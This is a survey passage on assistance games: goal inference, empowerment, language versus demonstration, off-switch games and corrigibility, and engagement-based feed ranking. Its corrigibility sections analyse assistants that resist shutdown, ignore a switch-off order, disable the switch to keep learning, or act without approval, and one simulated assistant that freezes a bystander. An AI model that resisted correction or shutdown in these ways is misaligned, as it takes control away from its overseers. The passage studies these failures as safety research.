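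Effective empowerment performed best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than a random one in two of them, so the comparison is little evidence of what good goal inference could achieve. None of these studies compares effective empowerment with AssistanceZero in the same game.

### Empowerment for programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. If a programmer's next few words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write them and leave the real decisions to her. To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs and had a language model estimate how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed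 above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, if the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, it suggests three words, because the combined probability is 0.81 after three and 0.57 after four.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a maximum length. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 against 21. They may have preferred it because it interrupted them less.

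The study shows that an assistant can become more pleasant to use without asking for anyone's preferences, but it was compared with a weak alternative that also did not try to infer goals. The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft worked similarly, acting only when it could confidently predict the builder's next action. It saved the simulated person 5 of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. Completing obvious next steps may be enough for a programmer who wants to stay in charge, but a builder gains more from an assistant that can work out what the unfinished parts of the building should look like.

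Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that only kept their options open would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. An assistant that inferred their goal would avoid this problem, but it would again face all the difficulties of inference.

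### People the assistant is not helping

Both approaches can harm bystanders. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated grids with movable boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve her goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random, in 100 random layouts for each row:

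| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them.

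In further tests, the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the layouts where he had previously lost some, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the method does not determine how much weight each person should get. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that covers many people and a wide range of possible goals, and that gives a higher score when power is spread more equally among those people.

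## What do stated instructions add to observed actions?

The assistant in the building game learned only from the builder's actions, and she could not tell it that the roof should be flat. The commuter could tell her app to avoid steep hills. If the app understood her, it might learn as much from that one sentence as from many mornings of her driving.

Her driving still has advantages as evidence. It takes her no extra effort and provides new data every day. She also bears the consequences of her choices, since taking the slower road makes her trip longer, whereas saying she prefers it commits her to nothing. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, adds that people's answers about imaginary situations may not match what they prefer once a task is under way.

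A person's actions depend on her abilities, her habits and what is possible that day, as well as on what she wants. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four reasons for where people keep things at home: where an object fits best, how easy it is to reach, what else people use with it, and where others would expect to find it. A robot that sees a large pot on the pantry floor can't tell whether the pot's owner likes it there or has no shelf deep enough.

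An instruction such as "never take the coast road in a storm" is useful before the first storm, and "unless I'm late" adds a condition that might take months of driving to reveal. But people leave things out. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), many people who taught a partner by chat immediately mentioned pink circles, the most valuable objects, but explained later or not at all that triangles were worthless. People can also misstate their reasons, as in the experiment with imaginary emails.

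In CIRL, the operator's actions can include sentences as well as turns, and the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule after either. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building assistance games for language models this way, with chat messages as the actions. To update on a sentence, the assistant needs the probability that the operator would say it, given what she wants.

### One formula for words, pushes and the off switch

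The designer can calculate this probability with the Boltzmann formula by adding a grounding function, as Jeon and colleagues propose. This function translates each thing the person could have said or done into something the assistant could do. The translation is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a sentence directly.

| What she does | What she could have done instead | What the assistant takes it to stand for |
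|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | That path |
| Picks one of two paths | Picked the other | The path she picked |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | What the robot had done so far, then standing still |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | What she had expected it to do |
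| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction | Every path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

For an instruction, the formula becomes:

P(instruction | θ) = exp(β × average reward of the paths that fit it) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the instructions she could have given

A robot can also learn from the instructions a person did not give. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

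The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it or spoken to it instead, so her choice suggests that stopping it was more appropriate. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a meta-choice.

### When her words and her driving disagree

Suppose the commuter tells her app to take the quickest way, then turns onto the river road, which is slower than the hill road. The app assigns equal probability to her wanting a quick route and her wanting a flat one. If she wants a quick route, the hill road is worth 2 to her and the river road 0. If she wants a flat route, the values are reversed. She could have said "quickest", which stands for the hill road, or "flattest", which stands for the river road.

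With β = 1, someone who wants a quick route says "quickest" 88% of the time and takes the river road 12% of the time. For someone who wants a flat route, the percentages are the other way round. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence, assuming that they are independent once θ is fixed:

- quick route: 0.50 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.053
- flat route: 0.50 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.053

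The sentence and the turn cancel out, and the belief stays at 0.50. But each kind of evidence can have its own β, so the designer can treat people as more careful speakers than drivers, or the reverse:

| β for words | β for driving | Belief that she wants a quick route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 |

Actions also outnumber instructions, so their evidence accumulates. If she takes the river road on all five weekday mornings, with β = 1, the probability that she wants a quick route falls to about 0.0003.

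That is far too confident if the five turns have a common cause. Suppose the app allows a 10% chance that the hill road was closed all week, which would have forced her onto the river road whatever she wanted. The five turns then have a probability of about 0.10 if she wants a quick route and 0.58 if she wants a flat one. Combined with her sentence, they leave the app's belief that she wants a quick route at 0.56, so a small doubt about the road is enough for one sentence to roughly offset five turns.

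### When telling works better than showing

In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues compared language and demonstration directly. They paired people as teacher and learner in a game with eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and fill. Some kinds were worth one point and the others minus one. The teacher knew the values, but only the learner could collect objects. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the round again while the learner watched.

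In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished the game. Learners who received messages knew more about the values afterwards than learners who watched demonstrations. The researchers estimated by regression that, for rules of average complexity, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with language as with demonstration, and that the gap widened for more complex rules. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

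A second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, hid the objects' colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers could still see which objects were valuable, but they could no longer write instructions such as "filled pink shapes", and their messages taught much less. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers could show good play without knowing how the objects looked to the learner. The commuter's instruction to "avoid ugly roads" is therefore useful only if her app has some measure of ugliness, but her driving can still teach the app to avoid particular roads.

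Statements also differ in whether they apply only to the current choice or to later ones too. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which say how good or bad a feature is. In its experiment, 99 people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one patch that the adviser could see, followed by zero, one or three unknown patches. People preferred instructions ("take the spotted red one") when there was only the visible patch, and descriptions ("blue is −2") when there were more to come.

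An assistant that took the advisers' 2,772 messages literally earned an average reward of 0.79 in unknown patches. A pragmatic assistant that also inferred how far ahead each adviser was thinking earned 0.94, slightly more than one that knew the number of patches (0.93). Pragmatic interpretation worked better here than with the coloured tiles, probably because everyone was deliberately giving advice. The advisers also picked their messages from menus, so the assistant never had to work out what their words meant.

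The distinction may explain why the commuter seems to contradict herself. If she said "take the quickest way" because she was late that morning, the instruction was for that one trip and doesn't conflict with her usual preference for the river road.

### An unclear request and a visible plan

People often leave a request vague because they expect their actions to make it clear. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) added speech to the assistance game and built an assistant, CLIPS, to interpret such requests. CLIPS assumes that a person makes a plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and mentions only a few of the steps. For each possible goal, it computes the probability of her actions with a Boltzmann model. A language model then estimates how likely she would be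 to describe the planned steps in the words she used.

CLIPS does not use the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, an assistant that had not moved yet might infer that the person needs no help with her goal.

In one set of tests, a simulated person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors. She might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and CLIPS uses her path to work out which one she means. In another case, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, so CLIPS fetches both. In a second set of tests, someone in a simulated household puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

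The table shows the average probability that the assistant gave to the true goal:

| Evidence | Gems (30 problems) | Household (25 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A random guess among four gems would score 0.25, so her actions revealed little by themselves but helped a lot to clarify her words. People who judged the gem problems averaged 0.67. However, the researchers designed the problems to contain such ambiguities and allowed only one instruction per gem problem because more would have made the goal obvious, whereas a real person could just say which gem she wants.

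CLIPS also acts as though the next step will remove all uncertainty, so it has no reason to ask a question.

### Language models that propose the goals

CLIPS starts with a fixed list of goals. A language model can instead suggest what people in a given situation are likely to want, which supplies the prior in Bayes' rule. *Language and Experience* (2025) mentions earlier work that used language models in this way. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), the model keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and updates the list and its probabilities as a conversation goes on. It estimates the likelihood by simulating the user under each goal and checking how well the real user's words fit. People can read this list more easily than the numbers in θ.

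Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues combined this kind of inference with observed actions in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025). In 967 simulated trials, a person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and started to make one of 30 recipes that the robot didn't know. Their robot, BALI, averaged 4.9 mistakes per meal, compared with 11.8 for a robot that used only actions and between 11.4 and 13.4 for three that relied on language.

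Better guesses about the recipe explain only part of this difference. BALI's first guess was right at 57.5% of the steps, hardly more often than the better language-based robots (about 56 to 57%). But its top three guesses included the right recipe 98% of the time, and it planned ahead for all the plausible recipes, which the language-based robots did not. Asking questions, about two per meal, improved BALI's first guess more than watching the cook did, raising its accuracy to between 75 and 79%, and reduced its mistakes to between three and four.

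The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot, which needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

Language models can also judge actions. In an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given a single action in a blocks puzzle and scored every candidate goal equally, as Bayes' rule would require, because the action didn't favour one goal over another. But such a score doesn't come with an explicit β or set of options, so a designer can't easily tell what assumptions about people it rests on. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as judges makes their system more variable and less transparent.

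### Learning a household's preferences by watching

Telling a kitchen-tidying robot where everything goes would be tedious. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) tested whether software could learn this from how people had arranged things before. They recruited 72 people online, who each arranged six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or other piece of furniture. The software was given some of a person's arrangements and had to place objects in another, which was sometimes half finished.

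Real people were less consistent than the artificial users in earlier research, who follow rules such as "put produce on the middle shelf". Someone might keep mugs together but not care which shelf they are on. Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, which uses a language model and records when an object has several acceptable places, reproduced people's arrangements better than the alternatives. When 108 online raters compared the systems' placements, it came first or second for each type of furniture. But the raters were judging how well the placements suited somebody else, so their approval is only indirect evidence that the owner would be satisfied.

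Newman proposes learning from corrections that people make anyway. In one example, a robot puts a blue object on the wrong shelf, its owner moves the object to the bottom shelf, and the robot puts the next blue object there. The owner doesn't have to stop and answer a question, but the robot has to guess that she moved the object because of its colour.

A person's actions also depend on what she thinks the robot can do. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni describe someone who unloads the glasses from a dishwasher herself because she doesn't trust the robot with them. Their robot infers which jobs its partner prefers to do. In simulations, it improved teamwork with some partners but not others, and it did best when its model of the human matched the partner.

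Some systems predict routines without trying to infer the reasons for them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) compares its robots with a simpler baseline, a language model that reads a log of the objects a resident moved on previous days and predicts what she will need next. In the paper's example log, she takes a mug to the coffee maker at 8:20. The model is instructed to predict only moves that genuinely help, but the log doesn't show which moves she would like help with, and she may enjoy making the coffee herself.

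### When should actions override words?

The assistant that fetched two keys did more than the person asked, but it did so to serve the purpose of her request. It would need much stronger evidence to do something she asked it not to do.

A person's actions are evidence that her instructions don't match what she wants if she could easily have done what she said, keeps doing something else in varied circumstances, and gives something up to do it. Suppose a commuter asks her navigation app for the quickest way but takes the river road for months, even when the quicker hill road is open and she is late. That is good reason to think that she misdescribed her preference or has changed her mind.

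Even these conditions are not always enough. Suppose someone who is trying to stop smoking tells her assistant not to order cigarettes, but several times a week she walks to the shop in the rain to buy some. She could have stayed at home, and she spent money and walked through rain to get them. Under the Boltzmann formula, each trip is evidence that she wants to smoke. But she may have given the instruction because she expected to make these trips, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant gives the trips more weight than the instruction, it will start ordering cigarettes.

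A mistake about which options a person noticed can have a similar effect. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who bought expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper packet. If she had also told her assistant to buy the cheapest peanuts, but it trusted her purchases more than her words, it would keep buying the expensive ones. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human can infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

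Letting actions override words also makes the assistant harder to correct. If it treats a driver's "stop suggesting the river road" as one observation against a hundred earlier turns onto that road, she may have to repeat herself many times before the suggestions stop. It would do better to follow the instruction for now and ask whether she wants the change to last. This works well for a route, but the smoker's answer may depend on whether the assistant asks her in the morning or late in the evening.

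## Does an assistant that is unsure of the goal accept correction?

A commuter can ignore an app that keeps suggesting the river road, but correction matters more when an assistant acts by itself. The simplest correction is to switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The goal of fetching coffee gives the machine this reason even if it has no survival instinct. Researchers call an assistant corrigible if it lets people stop or change it. Many of them are interested in assistance games because an assistant that is unsure of θ has a reason to be corrigible.

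### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. The assistant has a plan, but only the person knows what the plan is worth to her. The assistant can:

- act at once, which includes any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the plan and wait while she either allows it or switches the assistant off.

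Suppose the assistant thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

For any belief about the plan, the gain from deferring to such a person is the smaller of two numbers:

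- P(plan is good) × its average value when good;
- P(plan is bad) × its average cost when bad.

The numbers here are 6 and 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the assistant is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

The result holds only if her decision depends on what the plan is worth. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, so the assistant would do better to act at once.

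### When the person can be wrong

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is better than acting without asking only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the assistant defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

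| Belief that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who is always right | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that is certain of the plan gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses if she ever makes a mistake. Sometimes an assistant should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

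If she is Boltzmann-rational, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, she misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, so deferring is worth 3.3 and the assistant asks. She misjudges a plan worth 1 or −1 about 48% of the time, so deferring is worth about 0.12, less than the 0.2 from acting, and the assistant doesn't ask. This pattern is reassuring, but it comes from the Boltzmann formula. Real people may make more mistakes about important plans if those plans are harder to understand.

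A designer could try to keep the assistant deferring by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can make a confident assistant stop deferring. In its example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability e, perhaps because she is deceiving herself, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e. Booking without asking is therefore better once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

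Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. In the off-switch game, listening and obeying are a single choice, but they have the same value only if her answers are reliable enough. Neth adds that Rob might not even want to listen if it gave extra weight to the worst case or doubted that it would update its beliefs correctly.

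Neth's main objection is that getting the prior right may be just as hard as writing down the right reward function, the problem that led designers to turn to uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a person of limited rationality, but this does not show that it is sufficient.

### Believing in her judgement

Whether the assistant defers depends on how often it thinks she makes mistakes. Whether deferring helps her depends on how often she really does. These are the results for the plan with a 0.6 chance of being good:

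| Error rate the assistant assumes | Her real error rate | What it does | Real average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Defers | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Defers | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Acts at once | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Acts at once | 2 |

Overrating her judgement loses 0.5 here, because acting at once would have been worth 2. Underrating it loses 3.5 and removes her control. A designer might therefore want to program the assistant to believe that she never makes mistakes. It would then always defer, even though its model of her was wrong.

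But Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that such an assistant would learn the wrong lesson whenever she approved a harmful plan by mistake. Neth adds that an assistant that can't model people as sending misleading signals would do badly at tasks that require understanding such signals, such as the negotiation game *Diplomacy*.

### Later rounds, annoying questions and private information

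The original game lasts one round. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the assistant has two possible plans. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The assistant concludes that the first plan is bad, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. Its best policy is to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the second plan in the next one. Letting her answer "wait" as well as "switch off" solves this problem, because she can then reject a plan without ending the game. If she still chooses "switch off", the assistant can infer that the other plan isn't worth trying either.

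Asking also takes up her time. At 99% confidence, the table shows a gain of only 0.1 from deferring, so even slight annoyance outweighs it. People would not want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. Freedman and Gleave note that the assistants in their examples usually fail gently, by pausing or looking for more information, and seldom carry out a plan the person has just rejected.

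The assistant may also know something that she doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
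|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she allows the code only on version 2.0, and they average 1 point. The best they can do is average 1.75 points, which happens if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She is perfectly rational and the assistant's model of her is correct, so a better model of her would not make the assistant always ask.

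If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving her more information, or allowing the two a limited exchange of messages, can make the best assistant defer to her less often.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether assistants that accept oversight individually still do so when they interact. Suppose two rival companies have assistants that negotiate deals. If each assistant expects the other to act without approval, waiting for approval could lose the deal, so both have a reason to act without it.

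### When should an assistant disobey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. They proved that an optimal robot with a correct model obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives the wrong order, the robot can work out what she wants from her earlier orders and choose a better action than the one she just ordered. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

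This argument for disobedience depends on the robot's model of her preferences. Suppose a commuter can choose between three routes:

- 20 minutes with 100 metres of climbing;
- 25 minutes with 150 metres of climbing;
- 30 minutes with 200 metres of climbing.

She orders the middle route for its view of the sea. If her app's reward function includes only minutes and metres, no choice of weights makes that route score higher than all the others.

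In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

A wrong rationality parameter β did less harm to a robot that acted on the θ that best fitted her orders, because that robot took the same actions whatever β it assumed. The Bayesian robot would be optimal with a correct model, but a wrong β could change its actions, because β determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior.

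Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the person's first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether the θ that best fits that order alone would have led it to do what she asked. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks something that matters to her, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, the test made robots with missing features more useful.

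### A mistake in the program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this test fails. A faulty robot treats two different actions as the same one and always carries out the worse of them. It seems to predict her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then ignores her orders. The robot will therefore never switch off if that was the better action.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the reward function. Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, but in 10% of cases a programming error makes the assistant value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty assistant prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so no order can change what it does. The literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game was also impossible to steer, but only for some starting beliefs.

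The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the assistant does harm on average. Giving the person a shutdown button does not help if the faulty assistant can choose whether to obey it. The assistant is uncertain about θ, but not about the part of the program that contains the mistake.

If the programmers instead force the assistant to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then stop the assistant if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the program is correct and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. However, the faulty assistant may be able to avoid situations in which she can use the button. Carey considers two remedies:

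- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct assistant shut down instead of helping.
- A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing removes the reason to resist once it reaches the button, but even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button makes it do so.

Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong.

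### When the assistant has nothing more to learn

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about the plan's value only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection.

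Suppose an assistant thinks people have one of two goals, each equally likely. Serving the right goal is worth 10, serving the wrong one 0, and a compromise 5. If people switch the assistant off and pursue their goal without it, the result is worth 7, so the assistant prefers being switched off to compromising. But if it can stay on and watch people until it knows which goal is right, it can achieve 10. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

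Making the assistant's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help it accept correction. Deferring is useful only if people with different goals behave differently, and then the assistant can learn about their goals by watching them. If it can learn nothing from their behaviour, it averages over the goals it still considers possible and pursues that average as if it were a fixed objective.

If people want one of the two goals, they too are better off when the assistant stays on, because they get 10 instead of 7. The danger is that both goals may be wrong. People would then have a good reason to switch the assistant off, but the assistant could not represent that reason.

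Russell replied to the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. He first argued that the assistant should start with a weak prior that never rules out the truth, and should act cautiously and ask permission while it learns. If an AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour, it must have started by assigning zero probability to every other goal.

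Russell also argues that staying on to observe is itself a plan, and that people might object to it if, for instance, the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the assistant should propose it first. If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one close enough to give people 99.9% of the value, the result would probably still be far better than what they could achieve alone.

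Yudkowsky answers that the assistant will stop asking once it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule we can currently write down would settle on something far from what people want. An assistant with a flawed rule would not let anyone correct it, though nobody would need to switch off an assistant with a perfect one.

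Russell's replies are strongest when the assistant still has a lot to learn from people and can easily ask them. A wide prior is not enough to keep it open to correction if its model of how people act is wrong. The assistant that misunderstood a short-sighted driver never ruled out her true goal, but after three fuel stops it gave that goal a probability of only about 0.0001. If it were equally confident that a plan was worth 10 rather than −10, it would stop deferring to anyone it expected to be wrong more than once in 10,000 decisions.

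The prior would therefore have to cover both how people choose and what they want. Even then, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some wrong goals would fit all the behaviour just as well as the true one. Russell's 99.9% reply works only if acting on the inferred goal has nearly the same consequences as acting on the true one. The sensitivity theorems show that a nearly correct model of the human does not always ensure this.

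### Deference that doesn't depend on the goal

Some recent proposals make deference separate from the assistant's estimate of what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. limiting its side effects;
5. doing its task.

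For the agent in this paper, no amount of task success can make up for disobedience. The paper proves that the agent defers in a single round of the off-switch game with private information. For longer games, it gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, even if the agent has learned each objective with small errors.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. The method can start from any goal, so the agent does not already have to be trying to serve people's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's approach, in which the agent has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent does not need to be uncertain about its objective to accept shutdown.

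An agent that always obeys its off switch would stop a self-driving car even if a toddler inside pressed the switch, so its designers would have to decide who can reach it.

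## What do deployed systems learn from their users' behaviour?

Most of the assistants described so far exist only in simulations and small experiments. Several systems in everyday use also learn from what people do, and their developers have published enough to show what each one observes, infers and optimises.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

The social network X, formerly Twitter, orders its For You feed by predicting what each user will do with each post. It released the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported. In a May update, X (2026) lists 15 actions that a neural network predicts from the user's past activity. They include liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. The feed then ranks posts mainly by this score:

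score of a post = Σ (weight of the action × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. One with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.54, so it ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry.

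X observes a user's actions, predicts the probability that she will take further actions, and optimises a weighted sum of those probabilities. It does not infer a reward function for her. The weights take the place of a human model because they determine how strongly a reply counts as evidence that she wants to see a post.

Twitter's ranking worked similarly in 2023, using ten kinds of engagement. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared that ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user these tweets in random order,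 and the user said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which suggests they preferred it, despite their lower ratings of its political tweets.

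Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets by these ratings and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore satisfy readers without making the feed less divisive. The ratings are also imperfect evidence of what people want, since answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling.

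### Longer sessions, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model to show that a platform can misread engagement even if its only aim is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

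In the model, a person has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and her real preferences are those of the deliberate side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if it does, she carries on without thinking. The deliberate side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items only waste her time, but she can't leave until the impulsive side lets her. If an interesting item is worth v to her and the time it takes is worth w, then on average:

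items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − w) ÷ (1 − q) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

With v = 2 and w = 1, different kinds of content have these effects:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairly tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
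| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but she gains nothing from one and 10 from the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which it is offering. If it keeps making its content more tempting, sessions will lengthen until her deliberate side expects a loss from opening the app and she stops opening it.

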